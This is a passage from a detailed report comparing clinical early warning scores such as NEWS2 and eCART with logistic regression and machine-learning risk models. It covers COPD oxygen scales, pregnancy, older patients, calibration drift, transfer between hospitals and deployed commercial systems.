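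A small Finnish study doesn't settle the question. In *National early warning score (NEWS) and the new alternative SpO2 scale*, Tirkkonen, Karlsson and Skrifvars (2019) followed 886 patients whom a hospital's emergency team had visited. Using the alternative scale for the 104 with confirmed hypercapnic failure left the AUROC at 0.73 for predicting an immediate need for intensive care or a new decision to limit treatment. On balance, the alternative scale reduces false alarms in the patients it is meant for, but it probably also misses some deaths that the standard scale would have flagged.

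### When staff choose the wrong scale

Under the NEWS2 chart's instructions, staff should use the alternative SpO2 scale only under the direction of a qualified clinician. Asfour, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *P120 Evaluating the use of the NEWS2 SpO2 Scales in COPD patients*, checked 53 COPD inpatients in Leicester and found 30.2% on the wrong scale. About 28% of the patients on the standard scale should have been on the alternative one, and 31% of those on the alternative scale should have been on the standard one. Only 11% had had an arterial blood test, the best way to tell which scale a patient needs.

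A patient with pneumonia and no chronic lung disease who has a saturation of 89% on air scores 3 points too few on the alternative scale. If the same patient then reaches 97% on extra oxygen, the alternative scale gives a total of 5 instead of 2, which is enough for an urgent review. The last two rows of the table show the effect in large numbers of patients. In those who were only at risk of hypercapnic failure, the alternative scale detected fewer deaths and raised more false alarms. In patients with no known risk, it doubled the false alarms and detected hardly any more deaths.

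Staff also make informal exceptions. Saunders (2026), in *Della Calvey*, a coroner's report from Gwent in Wales, describes a woman of 78 with COPD and a urinary infection that had not cleared. Paramedics calculated a NEWS of 5, but they and staff at a local health board centre agreed to reduce it to 3 because of her COPD, although nobody knew her usual oxygen saturation. A score of 5 would have required admission to an acute hospital, but she stayed at home and died of sepsis six days later. Saunders concluded that she should have gone to hospital, but could not find that admission would probably have saved her. According to evidence at the inquest, such reductions were not unusual.

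The score's false alarms in COPD are easy to see at the bedside, because the chart shows 3 points next to the oxygen reading. In this case that visibility may have done harm, because the staff knew a common reason for the score to be too high and used it to explain a reading that may have had another cause, such as an early chest infection. A wrongly chosen scale is harder to notice, because the 0 it produces looks the same as the 0 for a healthy reading.

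Staff on respiratory wards routinely filter scores in this way. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, studied evenings, nights and weekends at a Nottingham hospital, in patients with at least one request for review because of possible deterioration. Only 6.5% of the 8,971 observation sets with a score of 5 or more led to an urgent medical review. Staff considered information that the total leaves out. Among patients on the highest level of oxygen, they requested a review for 16.0% of observation sets if the level had just risen and 4.7% if it had not. They also requested 101 reviews for patients who scored below 5, about 15% of all reviews. Some filtering may have been wrong, because 7.3% of the patients who never had an urgent review died, but some of them may already have been receiving all the treatment that doctors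 thought appropriate.

### Using the patient's own baseline

An exception rule depends on someone identifying the patient's condition correctly. A model can instead compare each reading with the same patient's earlier ones. Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration in patients with respiratory disease*, used data from 31,590 stays under Nottingham's respiratory doctors to build a logistic regression with 38 inputs. These included recent averages, changes since the last reading and whether a reading was stable. Pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature each had separate inputs for high and low values, so the model could capture risk that rises at both extremes.

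The regression predicted death or intensive care admission within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.906 in patients from 2020, whose data were not used to fit it. NEWS2 had an AUROC of 0.857, with the alternative oxygen scale already applied where the records indicated it. With nearly the same number of false alarms, the regression detected 82.3% of the observation sets that preceded these outcomes, compared with 74.2% for NEWS2.

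The gain was smaller in a set of hospital stays in which two doctors had identified 347 deteriorations needing treatment. At equal specificity, the regression and NEWS2 both detected 315 of them, the regression alone detected 12, NEWS2 alone detected 4, and both missed 16. The doctors had chosen mostly very sick patients, who often have high NEWS2 scores.

The model's fitted weights allow for a patient's baseline. In the version for treatable deterioration, a high current pulse raised the estimated risk, while a high recent average lowered it. Suppose the weights are 0.06 per beat for the current pulse and −0.04 for the recent average. Two otherwise identical patients have a pulse of 110, but one has averaged 100 and the other 70. The model's log-odds are 1.2 higher for the second patient, so the estimated odds of deterioration are about 3.3 times as high. NEWS2 gives both patients 1 point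 for pulse.

This approach can fail when a patient has been ill since arrival, because the average already includes the illness and the model treats a dangerous pulse as normal for that person. The researchers also left out the first two observation sets of each stay, whereas NEWS2 can be used from the first set. Their main results combine all respiratory patients, so the size of the benefit in COPD is unknown.

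More suitable inputs can help without making the formula much more complicated. Echevarria and colleagues also tested DECAF, a points-based score for COPD flare-ups that uses breathlessness, a low count of one type of white blood cell, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, acidic blood and an irregular heart rhythm. DECAF had an AUROC of 0.82 in patients whose data had not been used to build it, and outperformed every version of NEWS. But it needs blood tests and an X-ray, and it predicts the outcome from admission, so it can't replace repeated bedside checks. The results for DECAF and the Nottingham regression both support the view that inputs matter more than the form of the model.

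### Pregnancy and the days after birth

Vital signs vary widely in normal pregnancy, so hospitals have developed separate warning scores for maternity wards. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection in obstetric patients* (Arnolds, Carey and colleagues, 2022) tested three of these against general scores in 19,611 pregnant and postpartum patients at the University of Chicago. Among the women who did not deteriorate, about a quarter of the pulse readings were 94 or higher and about a quarter of the systolic pressures were 107 or lower. Each of these readings earns at least 1 point on NEWS.

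NEWS can also miss illness on these wards. High blood pressure disorders affected 27.9% of the women who deteriorated and 5.6% of the others. A systolic pressure of 170 mmHg can be an emergency in pregnancy, but NEWS gives no points for high systolic pressure below 220. Someone who looked only at the total score would therefore miss a reading that a midwife would see on the chart.

The comparison also included eCART, a random forest that uses vital signs, blood tests, age and any earlier stay in intensive care. Its developers had trained it on data from general wards, and Arnolds and colleagues applied it without changes. The table gives the AUROC for death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

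| Score | Designed for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | General wards | 0.86 |
| Modified Early Obstetric Warning System | Maternity wards | 0.74 |
| NEWS | General wards | 0.72 |
| Maternal Early Warning Criteria | Maternity wards | 0.71 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | General wards | 0.70 |
| Maternal Early Warning Trigger | Maternity wards | 0.65 |

A complex model developed in a different population therefore ranked these patients' risk better than the simple scores, including the three for maternity wards, did. This is direct evidence against the idea that simple models cope better with unusual physiology. But at a false alarm rate of about 3%, eCART detected 41% of the observation sets that preceded deterioration and NEWS detected 34%, a smaller gap than the AUROCs would lead one to expect.

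The evidence is also weaker than the number of patients suggests, because only 43 women deteriorated. The published confidence interval for eCART, 0.84 to 0.87, is probably too narrow, because the analysis counted every set of observations and each woman contributed many. The maternity scores were at a disadvantage because the records lacked some of their inputs, such as a nurse's concern or a persistent headache in a patient with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous high blood pressure disorder of pregnancy. The 41% detection rate required an alert at a predicted risk of only 0.6%, so a hospital could not assume its general-ward threshold would suit a maternity ward.

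The more complex scores were no better than pulse alone at detecting the 88 new infections. Pulse had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for eCART and 0.71 for NEWS. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) tested a newer version of eCART on general wards, where its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.831 for NEWS. eCART's lead over NEWS was larger on the maternity wards, but the versions and hospitals differ too much to attribute this to pregnancy.

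### Old age, absent fevers and slowed hearts

Old age can make a score too low. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of warning scores for older emergency patients, describes a 2022 Danish study in which NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. In an earlier study, patients over 80 still had a higher death rate after the researchers adjusted for other illnesses. The review suggests that frailty, as well as vital signs, may matter. Staff can see a patient's age, but they can't tell from the total how much extra risk to allow for.

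Adding age to the score is an obvious remedy. Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, reviewed 12 studies of altered versions of the score and found that in 11 of them, the new version predicted at least one outcome better than the original. One study, of 556,848 admissions, added age and removed blood pressure, consciousness, temperature and oxygen. The shorter score was better than NEWS2 at predicting transfer to intensive care but worse at predicting death within 24 hours. Age doesn't change during a stay, so extra points for it would bring every older patient closer to an alert even when their condition hadn't changed.

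This report's case for adjusting scores for patients who don't develop a fever, or whose medicines slow the heart, is based on clinical reasoning and arithmetic. Older people and those with weakened immune systems may have a serious infection with a normal temperature. Beta-blockers, common drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease, limit how fast the heart can beat in response to illness.

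Suppose two patients have sepsis. Both are alert and breathing room air, with a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% and a systolic pressure of 105 mmHg. The younger one has a temperature of 39.2°C and a pulse of 118. The older one takes a beta-blocker and has a temperature of 37.2°C and a pulse of 85, up from a usual 55.

| Patient | Breathing | Oxygen | Blood pressure | Temperature | Pulse | NEWS2 total |
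|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Older | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The younger patient gets an emergency response, but the older one doesn't reach the threshold for an urgent review. The score doesn't reveal the error, because both misleading readings score 0, as healthy ones do. To catch it, a nurse would have to know about the beta-blocker from the drug chart and remember the patient's usual pulse. New confusion, which can accompany infection in older people, would add 3 points and correct the total, but not every patient becomes confused.

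If the older patient's temperature fell below normal, a plain logistic regression could do even worse, as the invented one did for the woman from the cold flat. A model that uses the patient's baseline could do better. With the made-up weights of 0.06 and −0.04, a pulse of 85 in someone who averages 55 gives 3.3 times the odds that it gives in someone who averages 85, even if the model has no input for beta-blockers. The Nottingham model had no inputs for medicines or immune status, and its main results don't separate these patients, so this remains a prediction. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* notes that developers had not tested how most current warning scores perform in important subgroups.

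### What an exception rule costs

The alternative oxygen scale adds only one row to the NEWS2 table, but it makes the score depend on a diagnosis. Hodgson's group points out that the original NEWS doesn't need an accurate diagnosis, and that doctors often revise the diagnosis in the first hours of an emergency admission. The scale also scores saturation differently depending on whether the patient is receiving oxygen. A committee chose these values, but the rule is in effect an interaction like those a decision tree or neural network can fit from data.

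Each further exception doubles the number of versions of the score, so separate rules for lung disease, pregnancy, beta-blockers and weakened immunity would give 16 versions. If staff made each of the four choices correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, they would use the right version for only 66% of patients. Software could choose the version automatically, but it would need reliable records of diagnoses and medicines, and a nurse could no longer check the total with one small table.

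Pimentel and colleagues argue that extra complexity is justified only if it improves performance, since it brings new charts, staff training and a heavier workload. They suggest leaving the points alone and changing how staff respond to a high score in patients with chronic lung disease. That would keep the arithmetic simple, but it would rely on the same kind of judgement that lowered the Gwent patient's score from 5 to 3.

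## Comparisons in other hospitals and later years

Researchers can test a model on far more patients by running it on everyone admitted to another hospital, or to the same hospitals in later years, rather than only on unusual patients. Such tests are weak evidence about how a model would perform on the woman from the cold flat, but they use real deaths and diagnoses, and several studies ran simple and complex models on the same patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* attributes declining performance over time mainly to changes in the patients and in how common the outcome is. The link between a reading and the outcome can also grow stronger or weaker.

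### Nine years in US veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The models included regressions, a random forest and a neural network. The team trained them on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on nine later years of admissions.

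All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all came to overestimate the risk. As Van Calster and colleagues note, the share of admissions with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model whose average estimate stayed at 7.7% would have ended up predicting about 24% too many cases. The overestimate grew for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. These two models' estimates also matched the observed rates over a wider range of predicted risks, which covered more of the patients.

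Davis and colleagues linked the general overestimate to the falling rate of kidney injury. The gap between the models appeared when the relationships between the inputs and the outcome changed. Later patients were also older, took more medicines, and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes.

The same group repeated the comparison for death within 30 days in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), using models built on admissions from 2006 and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again remained stable while calibration declined. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers both outcomes and attributes the differences between the mortality models to case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patients a hospital admits. The random forest, the neural network and one of the regressions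 were less sensitive to case mix.

A change in case mix can make a regression less accurate even if nobody's risk changes. This could happen, for example, if the risk of death were flat until old age and then rose steeply, but the regression had only one weight for age group.

| Age | True risk | Regression's estimate | Share of patients at first | Share of patients later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 45% | 30% |
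| 60–79 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 45% | 60% |
| 80 and over | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10% | 10% |

At first, the regression's average estimate and the death rate are both 4.1%, because its errors cancel out. Later, the death rate is still 4.1% but the average estimate is 4.6%. A random forest that had learned a separate risk for each age group would be right in both periods. The regression also underestimates the risk of the oldest patients from the start, which the averages don't show.

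In the mortality study, one regression's calibration drifted only about as much as the random forest's. That regression had an L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero during fitting. Smaller weights probably helped because they make the estimates change less when the patients' characteristics change. A penalised regression has the same form as a plain one and is just as easy to read, so simplicity alone can't explain why the other regressions drifted more.

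Davis's thesis concludes that regressions need more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models. This is good evidence against the idea that simple models hold up better over time, because all the models were tested on the same patients for years. It is less informative about confident errors, because overestimating by 24% turns a true risk of 5% into about 6%. That might cause some unnecessary alerts but would rarely cause staff to miss a dying patient.

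### Studies in which logistic regression held up better

Other studies report the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope above 1 means a model's risk estimates are too close together. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, which is the concern when looking for confident errors. For example, if a model has a slope of 0.88 and its 50% estimates are correct, about 1.7% of the patients to whom it gives a 1% risk will have the outcome.

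*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes Iwagami and colleagues' study of readmissions. Logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 in later periods, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Deep networks underestimated the risk of the patients they ranked highest. The review concludes that the calibration of logistic regression often withstands drift, which is the opposite of what Davis found.

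The review's other examples are less favourable to regression. In one study of deaths among haemodialysis patients, logistic regression had a calibration slope as high as 1.567. The review calls this severe overestimation, but a slope above 1 means that the predicted risks were too moderate. If the model was right at 50%, about 90% of the patients given an 80% risk would have died, so it underestimated the risk of the sickest. *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* compares models that distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in young adults. The slopes were 0.903 for logistic regression, 0.995 for a neural network and 1.412 for a random forest. The regression's predictions were slightly too extreme, the network's had almost exactly the right spread and the forest's were too moderate.

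*Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* tested models that predict death after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. In a later group of patients, logistic regression and the methods that combine many trees kept calibration slopes close to 1, though several models mildly overestimated risk because the death rate was lower. Two simple models were the least stable: a single decision tree and naive Bayes, which treats every input as independent evidence.

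The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In the same study, Brier scores for death in hospital ranged from 0.032 to 0.045 in the first test group and from 0.026 to 0.031 in the later one. This drop doesn't by itself show that the models improved, because the score also tends to fall when deaths become rarer.

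EuroSCORE is also a logistic regression, and it overestimated mortality by a growing margin over a decade of heart operations in Britain and Ireland. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* notes that EuroSCORE II, its 18-input successor, has often had poor discrimination and calibration in other age groups, ethnic groups and types of operation.

These studies don't show that either kind of model reliably stays better calibrated. Davis's comparison deserves the most weight because it followed two outcomes for years in a national hospital system, but in it the choice of regression penalty mattered about as much as the choice between a regression and a random forest.

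### How far recalibration goes

A hospital can correct many of these errors without rebuilding the model. Recalibration adjusts the model's estimates to match recent outcomes. The simplest version adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. Bringing EuroSCORE's final average estimate of 7.6% down to the actual 2.8% would mean subtracting about 1.05, which would lower an estimate of 20% to about 8%.

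Platt scaling also multiplies the log-odds by a constant, which corrects the slope. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used this method because its sepsis and delirium data sets were small. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data. All of these methods change only the model's output, so they work as well for a deep network as for a regression. A study that compares models without recalibrating them therefore partly measures miscalibration that a hospital could fix with some local data.

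*Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, a 2019 benchmark, reports that the logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death in hospital, while the LSTMs looked reasonably well calibrated. It adds that Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct the logistic regression's estimates.

Whether this is enough depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the average risk has changed but the inputs still have the right relative weights, so a new constant is enough. In structural drift, the weights themselves are out of date and the model must be refitted. Fifteen of the 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between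 the earlier and later years. Yet when the researchers tested a model on later patients, it ranked them by risk as well as before and its calibration slopes stayed near 1, because the changes in the associations had partly cancelled out. Its average estimate was too high, however, in the last of the five periods compared.

Errors in the weights may not cancel out for an unusual patient. Suppose the weight for a low temperature should now be 0.5 higher and the weight for low blood pressure 0.5 lower. For the many patients who have both, the model's total is still right. For a patient who is cold but has normal blood pressure, such as the woman from the flat, the log-odds are 0.5 too low. Raising the constant by 0.5 would correct her estimate but make the estimates for everyone else wrong.

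*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models, which predicted mortality, readmission and pneumonia, from 2014 to 2023. A monitoring system triggered an update when a model's calibration worsened. The mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. These updates kept the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models stable but did not restore their accuracy, while the readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy.

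Recalibration can't separate patients to whom the model gives the same estimate. Suppose a thousand patients get estimates near 0.18%, nearly all of them healthy people with slow pulses, and three die. A recalibrated model would give all of them about 0.3%, including the woman from the cold flat, even if her real risk were 20%. Calibration graphs don't show such errors either. *Longitudinal Model Shifts* divides patients into equal-sized groups by predicted risk, which makes the curve less noisy, but a handful of badly misjudged patients would be hidden among the ordinary ones in their group.

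### From one intensive care database to another

More usually changes at once when a model moves to another hospital than when it stays at the same hospital for a few years. Tranchellini and colleagues measured the effect of moving models, using 216,536 stays from three intensive care databases. They trained networks on one database to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then ran them unchanged on another. The table gives the AUROC of their simpler convolutional network, which transferred best in three of the four directions.

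| Trained on | Used on | AUROC where trained | AUROC where used | AUROC of a network trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital | Swiss hospital | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.748 |
| Many US hospitals | Swiss hospital | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.748 |
| Swiss hospital | Boston hospital | 0.748 | 0.665 | 0.750 |
| Swiss hospital | Many US hospitals | 0.748 | 0.610 | 0.702 |

The Boston network's fall from 0.750 to 0.676 on the Swiss patients probably reflects a failure to transfer, because a network trained on Swiss patients scored 0.748. But a drop can also mean that the new patients are harder to predict. The Swiss network lost 0.138 in the American hospitals, where even a local network reached only 0.702, so about a third of the loss may be due to harder patients rather than poor transfer. A small drop can also hide poor transfer. The network trained on many US hospitals lost only 0.013 in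 Switzerland but still scored 0.059 below the local network.

Tranchellini and colleagues suggest that a simpler model that works in many hospitals may be better than a complex model that is slightly more accurate in a single hospital. Their main comparison doesn't test this for bedside scores or regressions, because all three of its models are deep networks. It therefore doesn't show whether a logistic regression moved from Boston to Switzerland would have lost more or less than 0.074.

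The networks do differ in complexity, though. InceptionTime, a convolutional network with 12 stacked modules, had the highest AUROC of the three networks when trained and tested within each of the three databases, but the lowest in three of the four transfers between databases. This fits Hand's argument that the last gains in accuracy come from details that don't hold in a new setting. But the differences are only a few hundredths, and the researchers used a single random seed, so another training run might change the order.

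A new network also needed little local data to match an imported one. A convolutional network trained on 10% of the Swiss training set, about 2,400 stays including roughly 150 with sepsis, scored 0.679, the same as the network from Boston. Adapting an imported network usually worked better than using it unchanged. With fewer than 8,000 local stays, the best approach was to continue training all of its weights on local patients. With 8,000 to 32,000, the best approach was to train on both hospitals' data while forcing the network to represent their patients in similar ways. Retraining only the last layers, the usual shortcut, did consistently worse.

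Some tests include a little adaptation that isn't labelled as such. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, moved an LSTM between Boston and Amsterdam. Before running it, they rescaled each hospital's patient readings by that hospital's average and spread, then filled remaining gaps with its averages. This removes some of the differences between hospitals. A hospital could do the same, but only after collecting its own records, and a comparison would be unfair if only one model's data were prepared this way.

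Reviews that pool many studies can't answer the question either. Lv, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, combined results from 72 studies of sepsis and its complications. For short-term death in sepsis, logistic regression had a pooled AUROC of 0.81 in validation data, and random forests and boosted trees scored 0.81 to 0.83. But the review pooled internal and external validation, and many of the studies tested their models on a random sample held back from the patients they had collected. The similar scores show that regression is competitive on patients like those it was trained on, but they are little evidence of how the models would compare at a new hospital.

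### A kidney model that scored 0.96 abroad

A recent study strongly favours deep networks. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three networks, boosted trees and a logistic regression at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea, then tested them at another Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on intensive care patients in Boston. According to the abstract, the networks scored 0.956 to 0.963 outside the training hospital, and the simpler baselines scored 0.630 to 0.686. Some of the researchers work for AITRICS, the company behind VC-MAES.

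Those figures come from one of the two outside hospitals and one of three prediction horizons. A prediction horizon is the time between the prediction and the injury. The table shows AUROCs at the shortest and longest horizons.

| Model | Ilsan, 0 hours | Chuncheon, 0 hours | Boston, 0 hours | Ilsan, 72 hours | Chuncheon, 72 hours | Boston, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.620 |
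| Boosted trees | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
| LSTM | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |

At 72 hours, however, logistic regression scored slightly higher than all three networks in Chuncheon, and boosted trees scored higher still. The regression's score fell by 0.042 from Ilsan to Chuncheon, while the LSTM's fell by 0.297. In Boston, the LSTM did worse than the regression and the convolutional network did only slightly better, but the transformer still did clearly better. Lee and colleagues' statement that the networks' advantage was greatest at the outside hospitals is true only of some horizons in Boston.

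The 0-hour horizon, called "diagnostic", is the moment when a patient meets the definition of kidney injury. The definition depends largely on how far creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, has risen above its lowest value in the previous 48 hours. A model that can follow creatinine over time is therefore close to checking whether the patient meets the definition, rather than forecasting.

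Creatinine is almost certainly among the 42 laboratory results that the models received. Suppose one patient has a new kidney injury, and their creatinine has risen from 0.6 to 1.0 mg/dL in two days. Another has chronic kidney disease and a steady level of 2.0. A regression that uses only the latest value would wrongly rank the second patient above the first. If it also received the lowest value from the previous 48 hours, it could learn a positive weight for the latest value and a negative weight for the lowest, much as the Nottingham regression did with current and average pulse. The paper's main text explains how each network received the series of readings, but not how the researchers condensed them for the regression.

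Raised creatinine was more common in Boston, where a quarter of patients had a level of 1.5 or higher, compared with 1.0 or higher in Chuncheon. If many of the Boston patients had long-standing kidney disease, that could explain why the regression did so much worse there. The problem would then be a missing input rather than the form of the model.

The inclusion rules may also have let the networks identify patients with kidney injury by the length of their records. These patients needed at least 72 hours of data before the injury, while the others needed a stay of only 24 hours. In Boston, three-quarters of all stays ended within 2.5 days. If these lengths and the 72-hour minimum refer to the same records, a rule that only counted the hours of data would rank at least 79% of pairs correctly at the 0-hour horizon. The networks could have learned such a rule because they received the readings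 in time order. The rule would work best where stays were shortest, which is where the networks scored highest. It would be much less accurate at the 72-hour horizon, when the last three days of data are unavailable. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they acknowledge that the inclusion rules made the patients unrepresentative.

An AUROC of 0.96 is also well above the usual range for forecasts. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that predict kidney injury 24 to 48 hours ahead, and found AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.87 in new hospitals or periods. At 48 hours in Boston, Lee and colleagues' networks scored 0.85 to 0.90, near the top of that range or just above it, and the regression scored 0.61. The networks' lead in Boston therefore doesn't depend entirely on the diagnostic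 horizon.

The size and direction of the errors matter as well as the ranking. Lee and colleagues chose each model's alert threshold at Ilsan and kept it in Boston, where 273 patients developed kidney injury. The table below shows how each model's alerts would have performed there.

| Model and horizon | Kidney injuries missed | Alerts among other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 0 hours | About 70 of 273 | 60% |
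| Transformer, 0 hours | About 1 of 273 | 19% |
| Logistic regression, 72 hours | About 77 of 273 | 60% |
| Transformer, 72 hours | About 5 of 273 | 93% |

The regression performed poorly in much the same way at both horizons. The transformer was excellent at one, but at the other it raised an alert for almost everyone. A hospital would notice those alerts within a day, but it might take months to notice the 77 patients the regression missed.

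The networks also differed from one another when Lee and colleagues simulated a ward that ran each model every 12 hours. With an alert threshold of 50%, the transformer trained at 0 hours raised false alarms for 7% to 8% of patients without kidney injury. The convolutional network, which had the highest AUROC at Ilsan, raised them for more than 98%. As kidney injury approached, the boosted trees ranked patients better at every hospital and for every training horizon. The LSTM trained to predict 72 hours ahead failed abruptly in Boston, falling from 0.738 three days before the injury to 0.513 when it occurred, even though the patients were becoming easier to recognise.

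Recalibration on each hospital's own data reduced the networks' Brier scores by 76% to 94% and the regression's by 49% to 88%, so the original estimates must have been far from the true risks. The LSTM's alert thresholds, which were between 72% and 82% at a hospital where 11% of patients developed kidney injury, make this plausible. Anyone who had read those outputs as probabilities would have seen many confident errors, most of which recalibration would have removed.

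### Sample size, inputs and the limits of an average

The studies above trained their models on different amounts of data, which can change which model performs best. In Tranchellini and colleagues' Swiss data, an LSTM trained on 5% of the patients scored 0.650 and a convolutional network scored 0.567. With all the training data, the LSTM scored 0.720 and the convolutional network 0.748. A regression with a dozen weights usually needs fewer patients than either, so it has an advantage in small studies that may disappear in large ones. A national data set like Davis's gives a flexible model the best chance of learning curves and interactions that still hold in later years.

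The number of inputs also confounds the comparison, because each additional input can be missing at the next hospital. The Boston database did not routinely contain three of the 51 inputs in the kidney study, including procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection. If the software fills in the same value for every patient, a plain regression's log-odds all shift by the same amount, which harms calibration but not ranking. Lee and colleagues' convolutional network also received indicators of which readings were missing. It could have learned from the Korean data to treat a missing procalcitonin test as a sign that nobody suspected an infection, which would be falsely reassuring in a database where the test is always missing.

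In *A simple real-time model for predicting acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients*, Simonov, Ugwuowo and colleagues (2019) chose a simple model partly because, they argued, complex models increase the risk of error and are harder to build into hospital software. Bakhit and colleagues suggest that using few inputs and recalibrating at each hospital matter more for transfer than a complex design. Their evidence is thin. A random forest with 20 inputs fell from 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.81 at five other sites, while a network that combined three designs went from 0.72 to 0.58 in one outside database and 0.80 in another. These models had different patients and hospitals, and the only logistic regression among the 13 studies had no external test. Only two studies formally assessed calibration.

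Even a fair comparison of averages could miss the errors that matter most here. Suppose a test includes 10,000 patients, of whom 500 die, and a model has an AUROC of 0.80. If five of the patients who died now get lower estimates than every survivor, the AUROC drops only to 0.792. The uncertainty in an AUROC is often much larger than that drop. For the kidney regression in Boston, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.595 to 0.663. The Brier score would hardly change either, because five patients in 10,000 can add at most 0.0005 to it.

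A fall from 0.75 to 0.68 could also come from thousands of small changes in rank among patients at moderate risk, without any estimates close to 0 or 1. The model with the larger fall might then be the safer one for unusual patients. To find out, researchers would have to count the deaths among patients with the lowest estimates and look at who those patients were.

Results for separate groups of patients can show differences that an average hides. Bakhit and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues of 76,957 hospital encounters, in which logistic regressions personalised to individual patients had an overall AUROC of 0.78 for predicting kidney injury a day ahead. In some high-risk groups, personalising the models raised the AUROC by as much as 0.13. This gain came from changing which patients the models learned from, while still using logistic regression. The study took place in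 a single hospital, so it doesn't show whether the gain would hold at others.

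## What deployed warning systems have shown

Most of the models compared so far ran only on stored records. Commercial warning systems run on hospital wards every day, using whatever readings staff have already entered. Researchers have compared several of these systems with points-based scores, and have repeatedly tested the most widely used sepsis model in the United States.

### Six scores at seven hospitals

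Edelson and colleagues compared six warning scores on 362,926 general-ward stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023, and found that eCART outperformed NEWS. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are points-based. The commercial products are eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic Systems' patient record software.

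The table below compares the scores, each at the alert threshold that produced about the same rate of false alarms as a NEWS of 7. Precision is the share of readings above the threshold that were taken in the 24 hours before a death or transfer.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Deteriorating patients detected | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 23.3% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
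| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 15.8% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 19.1% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 16.6% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 14.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.9% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

(The paper lists 0.831 for NEWS in a summary box but for NEWS2 in the full results.) At a lower threshold, chosen to match the detection rate of a NEWS score of 5, precision was 17.3% for eCART, 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for the Epic index. eCART therefore gave about five false alarms for each correct one, and the Epic index about fifteen.

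The researchers counted every missed patient as zero hours of warning, so the median warning times depend partly on how many patients each index missed. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorating patients, so its median was zero no matter how early its other alerts came. The Epic index missed 46%, so its median of one hour mostly reflects missed patients rather than late alerts.

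Two of the nine researchers, Edelson and Churpek, receive royalties from a patent on eCART, and Edelson also owns part of AgileMD, the company that sells it. Both therefore had a financial reason to prefer results that favored eCART over a competitor. Yale New Haven Health (2024) reports that it chose eCART for its hospitals based on these findings. Other teams have ranked the scores differently. Edelson and colleagues cite three academic studies in which the Epic index performed worse than it did at Yale, but in two of them it still appeared to outperform NEWS. Those studies defined deterioration differently, and one counted calls to the hospital's emergency team as deterioration, although staff may have made those calls because they had seen a high Epic score.

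### What kind of model each product is

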